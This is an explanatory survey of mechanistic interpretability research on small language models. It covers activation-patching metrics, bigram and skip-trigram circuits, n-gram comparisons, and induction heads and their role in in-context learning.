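An Othello move is always one token, but an answer in text may be several. A word's probability is then the product of its tokens' probabilities, each calculated given the tokens before it. If a model gives "decor" a probability of 0.02 and then gives "ations" 0.9, the probability of "decorations" is 0.018, and almost all of the uncertainty is about the first token. Nanda recommended studying single-token answers because the later tokens of a long answer are much easier to predict and may depend on different, simpler circuits. Two candidate answers may also begin with the same token, in which case the first token can't distinguish them.

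*Beyond Importance* (2026) proposes a measure for answers longer than one token. It adds up, over each step, the difference between the logits of the correct answer's token and the wrong answer's token. Both logits come from a text that contains the correct answer so far. Suppose the correct answer is "decorations", split into "decor" and "ations", and the wrong answer is "balloons", split into "ball" and "oons". After "decor", almost any model would prefer "ations" to "oons", whether or not it had understood the story, so the second step would add a large difference that tells us little about its understanding. The measure is also untested, because the paper's own data include only single-token answers.

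When a model writes text, each token it chooses becomes part of its next input. The same happens when a model plays Othello, but there a program can replay any sequence of moves and list the legal next ones. In a story, an early choice can change everything after it. Even if the most probable token had a probability of 0.9 at every step, random sampling would pick it 20 times in a row only 12% of the time. If removing part of a model changes its story at the second word, a researcher learns little from comparing the old and new versions word by word.

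Researchers can instead judge the whole text. Eldan and Li had GPT-4 grade stories as a teacher would grade a student's work. Finke and colleagues used a similar method to score 200 stories from each model, giving up to 100 points for originality, coherence, grammar and quality. When they replaced GPT-2's tokenizer with their own and kept the architecture the same, coherence rose by 26.7 points. These grades are useful for comparing models, but they don't connect a fault in a story to any part of the model.

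### Paired prompts and the logit difference

Researchers usually study a mechanism by reducing free text to a choice between two answers. Nanda's example uses the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the city of", with the answers "Paris" and "Rome". The prompts should be as similar as possible and have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one corresponds to a position in the other.

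*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) applies activation patching to a pair of prompts about the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, copying one component's activation from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run. If the prediction moves towards "Paris", that component carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks.

The table shows two possible results, with invented probabilities. The KL divergence is measured from the Eiffel Tower run and treats all other tokens as a single outcome.

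| Run | "Paris" | "Rome" | All other tokens | Logit difference, Paris minus Rome | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower prompt | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.37 | 3.00 | 0 |
| Colosseum prompt | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.37 | −3.00 | 1.71 |
| Colosseum prompt, patch A | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Colosseum prompt, patch B | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 1.72 |

Zhang and Nanda rescale the logit difference so that the Colosseum run scores 0 and the Eiffel Tower run scores 1. Patch A raises the logit difference from −3.00 to 0.69. That is 3.69 of the 6.00 between the two runs, so the patch scores 0.62.

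The logit difference doesn't change when both answers' logits shift equally. A component that raises the logits of all European capitals by the same amount makes "Paris" more probable but leaves its lead over "Rome" unchanged. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust this measure more than the alternatives, partly because contributions to it are mostly additive. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Zhang and Nanda also found that probabilities can fail to reveal components that work against the correct answer.

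### What the pair leaves out

Patching finds only what differs between the two prompts. The answer to both of Nanda's prompts is a city, so patching between them can't show how the model determines that the answer should be a city. To study that, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest a pair in which the answer to one prompt is the Colosseum's city and the answer to the other is its country. Patching between a prompt and its Italian version would show where the model represents the language.

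The way researchers alter the prompt also affects the results. Some add random noise to the landmark's token vectors instead of naming another landmark. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on facts in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, and found that noise made the most important feed-forward layers look two to five times as influential as swapping did. They prefer swapping because noise, like ablation with zeros, can put the model into an unnatural state.

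A logit difference also doesn't measure the probabilities of other tokens. Patches A and B have the same score, but patch B leaves "Paris" with a probability of only 0.02, slightly less than before the patch. A patch that made "Paris" and "Rome" equally likely just by damaging the model's predictions could look successful too, because the difference would be 0 and the score would be 0.5. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend also checking the probability of each answer.

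KL divergence compares the whole distributions, and in the table it shows that patch B restored nothing. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) also notes that a circuit can have a larger logit difference than the full model, which makes it look better than the model it is supposed to explain, whereas any departure from the model's predictions increases the KL divergence. But those departures include changes unrelated to landmarks, such as a shift between "the" and "a", so KL divergence brings back much of the variation that the paired prompts were meant to exclude.

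Both measures describe a single prediction, usually after a prompt chosen because it has one clearly right answer. Much of a story has no single right next word. After "The dog ran to the", the logit difference between "park" and "door" would measure only a preference between two good words. And even if a circuit for choosing "Paris" passed every test of faithfulness, meaning that it reproduced the model's choice when run alone, it wouldn't explain how the model continues the sentence after "Paris".

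## Predicting from single words and word pairs

A bigram rule predicts the next token from the current one alone. For example, "Obama" often follows "Barack", whatever came before. Bigram rules are the simplest useful kind of n-gram rule, which predicts from counts of short token sequences in the training data. They can't produce a coherent story, but they are among the easiest predictions to find in a model's weights, and researchers have looked for them in models with up to a billion parameters.

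### A model with no layers

Elhage and colleagues start with a transformer that has no layers at all. The current token's embedding x goes straight to the unembedding matrix, W_U:

logits = x · W_U

Multiplying the embedding table by the unembedding matrix gives a table with a row for each current token and a column for each possible next token. The model has no attention heads, so earlier tokens can't affect its prediction.

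Suppose that in the training text "upon" follows "once" 90% of the time, "again" 6% and "more" 4%. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match these frequencies, which they do if the logits are ln 0.90, ln 0.06 and ln 0.04. The best possible table therefore contains the logarithm of every bigram probability, plus an arbitrary constant for each row. A real model can only approximate this table. With 50,257 tokens, the table has 2.5 billion entries, but the two matrices have only 77 million parameters in total if each token's vector has 768 numbers.

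Every larger transformer also contains this product of the embedding and unembedding matrices, because the residual stream carries the current token's embedding directly to the unembedding. Other parts of a larger model predict some of the bigram statistics too. Elhage and colleagues found that the direct path often handles the rest, such as "Obama" following "Barack", which no general rule of grammar would predict.

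### Adding one layer of attention

In a one-layer model with attention heads but no feed-forward layer, the final vector is the sum of the current token's embedding and the heads' outputs. Elhage and colleagues multiply each part of this sum by the unembedding separately. Leaving out layer normalisation, biases and position information, the logits at position i are:

logits(i) = xᵢ · W_U + Σₕ Σⱼ weightₕ(i, j) · xⱼ · W_OVₕ · W_U

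The term before the plus sign is the bigram term from the model with no layers, and each head h adds another term. No earlier layer has changed the vectors, so xⱼ is the embedding of the token at position j. Two tables, each with a row and a column for every vocabulary entry, therefore describe each head. One comes from the QK circuit and gives the attention score for each pair of current and earlier tokens. The other comes from the OV circuit and gives the amount by which attending to a token raises or lowers the logit of each possible next token.

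Combining an entry from each table gives a skip-trigram, which links an earlier token and the current token to a next token. Elhage and colleagues found skip-trigrams by searching for large entries. For example, when "Israel" appears earlier in the text and the current token is "K", one skip-trigram makes "nes", the next piece of "Knesset", more likely. Others arise from quirks of the tokenizer. The name "Ralph" is a single token when a space comes before it, but splits into "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph. At "R", a head can attend to an earlier "Ralph" and make "alph" more likely.

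Most of the heads mainly copy, raising the probability of the token they attend to or of similar tokens. Elhage and colleagues measured this with the eigenvalues of the OV table, where a positive eigenvalue means some combination of tokens raises its own logits. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying heads. Positive eigenvalues don't prove that a head copies, because a table with only positive eigenvalues can still lower some tokens' own logits, but the measure agreed with the researchers' reading of the tables. Models with two or more layers can copy more flexibly, using induction heads.

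### Why "keep … in mind" also raises "keep … in bay"

A head's effect on a next token is its attention weight multiplied by an entry in the OV table. The current token affects only the attention weight, and the next token affects only the OV entry. Elhage and colleagues show that a head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must therefore also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

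Suppose that a head gives an earlier "keep" an attention weight of 0.5 whether the current token is "in" or "at", and that the OV table adds 4 to the logits of both "mind" and "bay" for each unit of attention. The head then makes these changes:

| Text so far | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" | Ideal change |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep … in | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | "mind" only |
| keep … at | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | "bay" only |

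The head also raises "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", and no other choice of numbers fixes this. The head adds nothing to "bay" after "in" only if the attention weight at "in" or the OV entry for "bay" is zero. A zero attention weight would stop it from raising "keep … in mind", and a zero OV entry would stop it from raising "keep … at bay".

Two heads could avoid wrong combinations such as "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". One would attend to "keep" only from "in" and raise "mind", and the other would attend to "keep" only from "at" and raise "bay". But a model has few heads and many phrases to predict. The bigram term can also lower "bay" after "in", but it does so in every text, whether or not "keep" appears. Elhage and colleagues describe the wrong combinations as a bug, but think the trade-off is probably worthwhile for the model overall. They found such errors often but did not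 measure how much they add to the loss.

Skip-trigrams also compete with one another, because a head's attention weights must sum to one. Suppose that Mia likes cake and hates soup, while Leo likes soup and hates cake. A text names one child and one food, followed by a colon and either "yum" or "yuck". Adding separate contributions from the name and the food can't predict the right word in all four cases. Together, the two "yum" cases (Mia with cake and Leo with soup) contain the same names and foods as the two "yuck" cases, so the contributions toward "yum" have the same total in both pairs, but the total would have to be higher for the "yum" cases.

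A one-layer model can solve this with two heads. When the name is Leo, one head attends so strongly to the name that it ignores the food and adds nothing to the logits. When the name is Mia, that head attends to the food, raising "yum" for cake and "yuck" for soup. The other head does the reverse. The QK and OV tables describe both heads exactly, but someone reading a single entry, such as the one linking cake to "yum", would not see that it has no effect when the name is Leo.

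Reading a list of skip-trigrams gives only a limited understanding of even a one-layer model. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding to that of someone looking at the weights of a giant linear regression. The algorithm is no longer a mystery, but the tables have billions of entries, too many to keep in one's head. Tokens also compete for attention, which makes the task harder because the effect of one entry depends on which other tokens are in the text.

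### Traces of the training text

An ordinary feed-forward layer can't be reduced to such tables, because its nonlinear function mixes all of its inputs. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-based Decomposition*, avoid this by using a bilinear layer, in which each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of its input:

neuron(x) = (w · x) × (v · x)

If x is the sum of two token vectors a and b, (w·x)(v·x) expands into four products, (w·a)(v·a), (w·a)(v·b), (w·b)(v·a) and (w·b)(v·b). Each involves at most two tokens, so researchers can calculate how strongly any pair of tokens affects a given next token without running the model. The current token paired with itself contributes to a bigram prediction, and the current token paired with an earlier one contributes to a skip-trigram prediction.

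Pearce and colleagues trained a one-layer model of this kind on TinyStories. Its strongest bigrams included "little", "the" and "young" before "girl", and "named", "who" and "nodded" after it. They then looked for skip-trigrams that predict a quotation mark. In one head, 99 of the 100 largest weights combined a verb of speaking, such as "say" or "whisper", with a comma or a colon. Other heads predicted closing quotation marks, and one of them did so from an earlier quotation mark followed by punctuation.

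Finke and colleagues used the same kind of model to test whether the stock phrases in TinyStories affect the weights. They trained one model on TinyStories and one on SimpleStories, each with about 8 million parameters, and calculated a bigram table for each that includes the feed-forward layer's contribution. Most entries followed a normal distribution, but there was a long tail of much larger ones. They sorted the 10,000 largest outliers into pieces of a split word (such as "decor" and "ations"), pairs of whole words, and everything else.

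Split words were very common among the outliers in both models. The TinyStories model had more pairs of whole words near the top than the SimpleStories model. Its largest entry linked the marker that opens a story to "once", and "once" followed by "upon" ranked 70th. "Ran to" and "decided to" were also in the top 100. Of the ten high-ranking entries that Finke and colleagues list for the SimpleStories model, nine are split words, such as "anx" followed by "iety", and the only pair of whole words is "want to".

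Stray characters from encoding errors in TinyStories made up another 6–10% of that model's outliers. These entries are the clearest traces of the corpus, since nothing in English would lead a model to learn them. The evidence about stock phrases is good but limited, because it comes from one model per corpus and a table that leaves out attention between tokens.

### How word pairs get into the weights

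In *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, Im, Oh and colleagues (2026) derived formulas for how associations between tokens form at the start of training. They studied attention-only models whose residual stream has one dimension for each vocabulary entry, so the weights can be read directly as tables of token pairs.

When the weights are close to zero, the model gives every token in a vocabulary of size V the same probability, 1/V. Each training step raises the tokens that actually come next and lowers the others, in proportion to the error in their probabilities. After one step with learning rate η, the output matrix's entry for current token i and next token j is approximately:

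η × [P(i) × P(j after i) − P(i)/V]

Suppose "red" is one token in 1,000, "truck" follows it 5% of the time, and the vocabulary has 3,000 words. The expression in brackets is then about 0.00005 for "red" and "truck", and about −0.0000003 for "red" and a word that never follows it. Because every value is multiplied by P(i), the model learns what follows common words faster than what follows rare ones. The ideal table of log-probabilities is not weighted by P(i).

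The other weights start changing later. The value matrices (the OV circuit) get no useful signal until the output matrix has moved away from zero, and the attention weights get none until both have. After s steps, the output matrix has grown in proportion to sη, the value matrices to (sη)² and the attention weights to (sη)⁴. Since sη is well below 1 in this early stage, the output matrix grows fastest and the model learns word pairs first.

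The formulas for the value and attention weights combine bigrams with longer-range statistics. One records which words tend to appear anywhere before a given word in a text, linking "fish" to "pond", "lake" and "water". Another groups words that tend to follow the same words, such as "happy", "sad" and "excited".

Im and colleagues tested the formulas on a three-layer model trained on TinyStories, using only the 3,000 most common words. They measured the cosine similarity between the predicted and learned weights, which is 1 when the two sets differ only in overall scale. It stayed at 0.9 or higher for 30 passes through the data and above 0.7 for 100, although the proof guarantees a close match only for the first few steps. But the model still predicted poorly after 100 passes. Its loss had fallen from 8.00 nats, equivalent to choosing evenly among all 3,000 words, to 5.35, equivalent to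 choosing evenly among about 210.

They also compared the formulas with Pythia-1.4B, which has feed-forward layers. Early in training, similarities between its token representations closely matched the predictions in every layer, and its attention weights matched in every layer except the first. The match weakened as training continued, starting with the earlier layers.

### Looking for bigrams in larger models

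Chang and Bergen (2025) looked for something like a bigram table in fully trained models. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, they searched Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters and three sizes of GPT-2 for a small set of weights that makes bigram predictions when all other weights are set to zero.

They left the trained weights unchanged and learned a mask, which multiplies each weight by a number between 0 and 1. The mask's training loss was:

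cross-entropy with the bigram probabilities + λ × average mask value

The cross-entropy term rewards a masked model for matching the bigram probabilities, while the other term penalises it for keeping weights. A larger λ gives a smaller subnetwork. During training, Chang and Bergen gradually pushed the mask values towards 0 or 1, until each weight was either removed or kept. The mask did not apply to the embeddings, the unembeddings or layer normalisation.

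They then correlated the subnetwork's loss on each token with that of a real bigram model. For every model, the best subnetwork's correlation was above 0.95, compared with 0.58 to 0.74 for the full models. Correlations stopped improving at about 10 million active parameters, regardless of model size. Smaller subnetworks did nearly as well. In Pythia-1B, a subnetwork of 1.4 million parameters, or 0.17% of those outside the embeddings, reached 0.959.

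The first feed-forward layer had more of these parameters than any other. In the full models, the first layer makes the activations much more like those at the final layer, which the model uses to predict the next token. The subnetworks often reproduced this change. In Pythia-160M's subnetwork, the typical rotation needed to turn the activations into the final ones fell from 68.5 to 34.5 degrees across the first layer. Random subnetworks with the same number of weights in each part of the model did not come close to this drop.

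Removing the bigram subnetwork did severe damage. Given the prompt "This is a sentence that", GPT-2 large without its bigram subnetwork produced nothing but line breaks. Removing a random set of weights of the same size and layout had almost no effect on the loss, and the model still wrote normal sentences. Chang and Bergen also searched for the small subnetwork that best preserves the full model's predictions. In Pythia-1B, that subnetwork contained 38% of the bigram subnetwork's weights, about 15 times the overlap expected by chance.

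A strong search method might build a bigram predictor out of weights that normally do something else. To test for this, Chang and Bergen repeated the search on models with random weights, without penalizing the subnetwork's size.

| Correlation with the bigram model | Pythia-160M | Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork of the trained model | 0.964 | 0.987 |
| Subnetwork of a random model | 0.787 | 0.896 |
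| Subnetwork of a random model with trained embeddings | 0.965 | 0.986 |
| Trained embeddings alone, no subnetwork | 0.305 | 0.628 |

When the embeddings and unembeddings were trained, searching for a bigram subnetwork worked as well in random layers as in trained ones. Finding such a subnetwork is therefore weak evidence that the trained layers store bigrams. The embeddings contain much of the information, but they don't form a good bigram table by themselves, whereas in a model with no layers they would.

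The removal experiment is better evidence that the chosen weights matter, but like any ablation, it doesn't show what those weights compute. Chang and Bergen note that the change in the first layer would fit the idea that the full models make a bigram prediction first and then refine it, but they do not claim that the models work this way.

### How far longer counts can go

*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) compares a model's predictions with those of rules based on counts from its training text, without looking inside the model. Each rule uses up to seven recent tokens, each marked with one of three symbols. A plus sign keeps the token, a minus sign drops it, and an asterisk allows any token in its place.

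For the context "the tired dog", the rule +++ looks up what follows those three words. If "the tired dog" occurs 20 times in the training text and "slept" comes next 8 times, the rule gives "slept" a probability of 0.4. The rule +−+ looks up what follows "the dog". The rule +∗+ looks up what follows any three-word sequence that starts with "the" and ends with "dog", such as "the brown dog", so it can make a prediction even if "the tired dog" never occurred in training.

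Nguyen trained a 160-million-parameter model on TinyStories and tested it on 100 new stories. For each of about 22,000 predictions, Nguyen chose the rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's by total variation distance. The table gives the percentage of predictions for which the chosen rule and the model had the same most probable token.

| Rules allowed | 1 token of context | 3 tokens | 5 tokens | 7 tokens |
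|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep, drop or allow any token | 30.0 | 54.3 | 68.8 | 78.0 |
| Keep or drop | 30.0 | 53.1 | 64.8 | 71.1 |
| Keep only the most recent tokens | 30.0 | 52.2 | 61.5 | 65.6 |
| Longest recent sequence found in training | 30.0 | 48.7 | 54.6 | 56.7 |

Choosing rules by a different distance measure raised the best result to 79%. On Wikipedia, the figure was 68% for a model with 1.4 billion parameters.

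These percentages are easy to overinterpret because Nguyen chose each rule after seeing the model's prediction, and with hundreds of rules available, some will agree with the model by luck. Nguyen points out that a set of rules with one for every word in the vocabulary, each giving its word a probability of 1, would always match the model's top choice. The actual rules do better than this, since the average distance between their probabilities and the model's fell from 0.74 with one token of context to 0.27 with seven. But the only method in the table that doesn't use the model's prediction, which relies on the longest recent sequence found in training, agreed with the model 56.7% of the time.

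Nguyen calls the rules descriptions, not explanations, because explaining a prediction would require knowing in advance which rule applies and why. In one test story, the words "Roxy loved to" come before "climb". The model's top prediction was "play". The closest rule, which matches a full stop, any token and then "loved to", also predicted "play". This agreement doesn't show that the model ignored Roxy's name, or that it used anything like this rule.

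Nguyen also trained five models on the same stories in different orders. When the models made similar predictions for a context, a rule usually gave a close match, even if the context was rare in the training text. During training, a model's predictions first moved towards the simple rules. They later moved away from rules with four or fewer tokens of context while still approaching those with six or seven.

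More recently, researchers have given n-gram counts directly to transformers. Magnusson, Smith and Koh (2026), in *The COUNT*, store the most common next tokens after sequences in the training corpus. At each position, their method looks up the sequences that end there, takes a frequency-weighted average of the unembedding vectors of the likely next tokens, and adds the result to the current token's embedding. In tests on models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters, standard transformers needed 46–89% more computation to reach the same loss.

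This suggests that ordinary models of this size use some of their training to learn what a table of counts could supply. But the largest table takes up 797 gigabytes, about 200 times as much as the weights of a billion-parameter model at four bytes per weight, so some of the improvement may come from rare sequences that a model of this size could not have memorised.

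## Copying from earlier in the text

Counts from the training text do not help a model predict a name it has never seen. If a story introduces a character called Zelko, no bigram statistic links "Zel" to "ko", but the story does from the first mention. A pair of attention heads in different layers can use that link. The later head is called an induction head, by analogy with inductive reasoning: if "ko" followed "Zel" once, it will probably follow "Zel" again.

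### The circuit, token by token

Suppose that the tokenizer splits Zelko into "Zel" and "ko", and that the text so far is "Zelko ran home. Then Zel".

In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. Its OV circuit copies the previous token's vector into directions of the residual stream that the token embeddings do not use. Each position then holds information about both its own token and the previous one.

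| Position | Token | Record of the preceding token | Does the record match the current token, "Zel"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Zel | none | no |
| 2 | ko | Zel | yes |
| 3 | ran | ko | no |
| 4 | home | ran | no |
| 5 | . | home | no |
| 6 | Then | . | no |
| 7 | Zel | Then | no |

In the second layer, the induction head's QK circuit compares the token at position 7 with the record at every position. The only match is at position 2, so the head attends to "ko" and not to the earlier "Zel". Its OV circuit then copies "ko", which raises that token's logit.

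The token "ko" determines what the head copies but has almost no influence on where it attends. The circuit can therefore complete a pair of tokens that never occurred together in training. Elhage and colleagues confirmed this with repeated sequences of random tokens, which the heads continued correctly. When there is no match, an induction head attends mainly to a special token at the start of the text and adds almost nothing.

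### How the two heads combine

Let eⱼ be the embedding of the token at position j, and let the numbers 1 and 2 in the matrix names stand for the layers. If the first head attends only to the previous token, and one leaves out positions and layer normalisation, the residual stream after the first layer is:

xⱼ = eⱼ + eⱼ₋₁ · W_OV1

The second head's score, before scaling, is xᵢ · W_QK2 · xⱼᵀ. Substituting the expression for x on both sides gives four terms, and this one performs the matching:

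eᵢ · W_QK2 · W_OV1ᵀ · eⱼ₋₁ᵀ

An induction head compares the current token i with the token before position j. Calculating this comparison for every pair of vocabulary entries gives a table whose diagonal entries, where the two tokens are the same, are large. The head's OV table then determines which logits the head raises, as in a one-layer model.

The matching position needs a high attention score because the softmax spreads attention over the whole text. In a text of 100 tokens where every other position scores 0, a score of 8 gives the match a weight of 0.97, while a score of 4 gives it only 0.36.

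Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement K-composition because the earlier head's output affects the keys, the vectors that a later head compares with the current position's query. In Q-composition, the earlier output affects the query instead. In V-composition, the later head copies what the earlier one wrote, so the two act like a single head that moves information in two steps. V-composition had little effect on the loss in their two-layer model. They first reported that the only significant composition was with one previous-token head, but later found a bug in that calculation. After fixing it, they found that two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

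According to *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), GPT-2 seems to have a second version of the circuit. At the second "Zel", an earlier head attends to the first "Zel" and copies its position vector. The induction head shifts that position forward by one and attends to the token there. This version uses Q-composition and works only in models that add position vectors to the residual stream.

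The whole circuit can be visible in the weights of a very small model. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer model with one head per layer to read a list of items and their labels and then give the label of one item. One block stood out in each matrix: the first layer's attention matrix linked each position to the one before, the second layer's linked each token to its own copy in the first layer's output, and the output matrix passed on the token that the second head had retrieved.

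They then analysed a simplified version of the model and proved that, under idealised conditions, training can change only 19 independent quantities, however large the model is. Only three of them grew large, one for each step of the circuit. A model that could learn only those three developed the circuit slightly faster, so the other 16 weren't needed.

### How researchers detect induction heads

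Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by what it does on a repeated sequence of random tokens. It must have two properties:

- Prefix matching: from each token, the head attends to the token that followed the same token earlier. The score is the average attention it pays to those positions.
- Copying: the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to, relative to the average logit.

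Random tokens matter because in ordinary text a simpler copying head could score well by attending to any earlier word that would make sense next. Scores vary continuously across heads, but a clear group scores far above chance.

Researchers can also calculate both properties from the weights. For copying, they measure how positive the eigenvalues of the OV table are. For prefix matching, they build the table of current and preceding tokens described above and add up its diagonal. In building the table, they give the most weight to the earlier heads that attend most to the previous token. In small attention-only models, both calculations agreed well with the scores from random text.

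In a comment published with the 2022 paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported a stricter test on two-layer models. Unlike the evidence above, it measured how much of a head's effect the simple description explains. Researchers at Redwood replaced a head's attention scores with idealised ones and checked how much of the head's contribution to the loss remained. For the first head, the simple description is exact attention to the previous token, and this preserved 99%. For the induction head, it is attention only to the start of the text and to exact matches, which preserved about 65%. Adding matches of two tokens in a row preserved another 10%.

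Behaviour alone also can't show which version of the circuit a model has. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) describes the weights as combinations of elementary actions, such as matching identical tokens or moving back one position, so that a program can identify the circuits in a trained model. When several circuits could solve the same task, the model's random starting weights determined which one it learned.

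### Why one small layer isn't enough

In a one-layer model, the score between two positions depends only on what is at those positions. The vector at position 2 contains "ko" and its position, but nothing about the "Zel" before it, so a head has no direct way to find the right "ko". Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that more heads or longer vectors can make up for the missing layer only if the model grows in proportion to the length of the text.

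Their proof turns the model into a way of sending messages. Alice has a list of bits, such as 1, 0, 1, 1. Bob wants to know one of them, say the third, but Alice doesn't know which. They write a text together in which Bob fills the odd positions and Alice the even ones. Bob writes "?" before the bit he wants and 0 before the others, and the text ends with another "?":

0 **1** 0 **0** ? **1** 0 **1** ?

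A model that solves the induction task must continue this with 1, because 1 followed the earlier "?". Each head's output at the last position is a weighted average over the text. In a one-layer model, Alice can calculate her tokens' share of that average without knowing where Bob put his "?", because her tokens' vectors don't depend on his. She sends Bob her share and its total weight for each head. Bob adds his own tokens' share and calculates the answer.

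If the model has h heads, vectors of m numbers and p bits of precision, Alice's message is about h × m × p bits long. A message that lets Bob recover any bit must be at least as long as her list, since otherwise two different lists would produce the same message. So h × m × p must grow at least in proportion to the length of the text. The argument fails with two layers, because the first layer can copy Bob's "?" into the vector of Alice's next bit. Two layers need only a fixed number of heads and dimensions, and precision that grows with the logarithm of the text's length.

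The theorem doesn't explain why real one-layer models lack induction heads. For a layer with 12 heads, 768 dimensions and 16-bit numbers, h × m × p is about 147,000, far more than the bound requires for a text of 8,192 tokens. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) likewise describes such results as trade-offs between size and precision, not as proof that a given number of heads must fail regardless of width. The practical evidence comes from training, where induction heads never formed in the one-layer models that Olsson and colleagues examined.

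### The 2022 case that induction heads drive in-context learning

In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier text to improve its predictions. Olsson and colleagues measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. They studied 34 models, from one-layer transformers to one with 13 billion parameters, and proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in all of them. In models with at least two layers, the difference settled at about 0.4 nats, which makes the correct token about 1.5 times as probable late in the text as early on. The improvement appeared during the same short period of training as the induction heads.

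Two experiments on small models went beyond this correlation. One gave the heads a "smeared key", a learned blend of the keys for a token and the token before it. This gives a single layer the information that normally requires a previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual.

The other experiment removed heads one at a time from models with up to six layers. In attention-only models, almost all of the in-context learning came from induction heads. The researchers kept every later attention pattern fixed during these ablations, so the result measures what a head copies and leaves out how previous-token heads help other heads find the right place. In models with feed-forward layers, removing a head can also disrupt neurons that depend on it, so the head's own contribution is less certain.

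The researchers did no ablations on the large models. They had only 14 or 15 training snapshots of each, compared with 200 for the small ones, which makes it less surprising that two changes seemed to coincide. They rated their evidence as follows:

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with feed-forward layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
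| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The alternative they took most seriously was that large models develop other circuits of cooperating heads at the same time, and that these circuits together matter more.

They also found heads in the 13-billion-parameter model that pass the random-token test but do more than copy literally. One attends to the corresponding word when the same passage appears in English, French and German. Another works on lists in which each line fits a template, such as a month followed by an animal, and ends with a number for that template. It directs about 65% of its attention to earlier lines that fit the same template. These examples make it plausible that one mechanism supports both copying and looser analogies, but we can't tell from a few chosen heads how common this is.

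The measure weakens the argument for large models. The difference was about 0.4 nats for both a two-layer model and the largest one, because large models gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens. Large models are much better at learning a new task from a few examples in the prompt, so a measure that hardly changes with size must miss much of that ability.

### In-context learning without copying

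Sahin, Feucht and colleagues directly tested the connection between copying and in-context learning in *In-Context Learning Without Copying* (2025). They trained a language model as usual but omitted from the loss every token that an induction head could have predicted correctly. This excluded 31.7% of tokens and removed most of the incentive to copy.

The resulting model had fewer and weaker induction heads and was much worse at repeating sequences. But on tasks where the answer doesn't appear in the prompt, it performed about as well as a normally trained model, and better on 13 of 21. This kind of in-context learning therefore doesn't require strong copying. The result is compatible with the 2022 ablations, which measured average loss on ordinary text, where repeated names and phrases are common. But it counts against extending the 2022 conclusion from that loss to everything called in-context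 learning.

### Induction heads as smoothed n-gram counts

A text may contain several matches or only partial ones, so the rule "find the last match and copy what followed" is too simple even for literal copying. In *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) worked out what an induction circuit computes in such cases. They used artificial sequences built from five different tokens, in which each pair of consecutive tokens determines the probabilities of the next token. These probabilities are set randomly for each sequence, so a model can learn them only from the sequence itself.

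A direct approach would find every earlier place where the same two tokens occurred and count what came next. But exact matches are rare in a short sequence, and any token that hasn't yet followed the pair gets a probability of zero. An induction head with moderate attention scores avoids this by also using partial matches. If each matching token adds β to the score, the probability of a next token m is:

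P(m) = (sum of e^(β × matches) over earlier places where m came next) / (the same sum over all earlier places)

Suppose β is 2. One earlier place matches both tokens and continues with "ran", three match one token and continue with "sat", and ten match neither and continue with other words. A full match has a weight of e⁴, or about 54.6, a half match has a weight of 7.4, and a non-match has a weight of 1. The head gives "ran" a probability of 0.63, "sat" 0.26, and the other words 0.12 in total. If β is 5, "ran" gets 0.98, which is close to strict counting.

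The head's attention scale therefore controls how much it relies on shorter contexts. Decades before transformers, statisticians used a similar mixture of long and short n-grams in language models, but the proportions didn't adapt to each text. The transformer relies more on partial matches when the text has no full ones, and it can also match the older of the two tokens without the newer one.

A token at the start of the sequence provides a second kind of smoothing. The head can give this token a fixed share of its attention, which acts like adding the same small fraction to the count of every possible next token.

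D'Angelo and colleagues found that trained models use these methods. When rules for longer contexts resembled those for shorter ones, a standard two-layer transformer with feed-forward layers attended to both full and half matches. A version of the circuit with hand-set weights and only two trainable parameters predicted equally well. In the models whose attention weights they could read directly, a match on the most recent token received more weight than a match on the older one, which is correct for these sequences.

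This account could explain part of what Redwood's idealised head was missing, since that head ignored partial matches. But it comes from sequences with a vocabulary of five tokens and contexts of two tokens. Natural text has a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, many similar in meaning, and nobody has shown that the same formula describes an induction head there.

### When copying fails

An induction head doesn't help predict a name the first time it appears, and it can make predictions worse when a familiar token has a new continuation. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. Olsson and colleagues found that the loss on "Potter" rose when induction heads formed, because the model now predicted "Dursley" again. The loss fell sharply on the last token of "Dursleys", which had occurred before.

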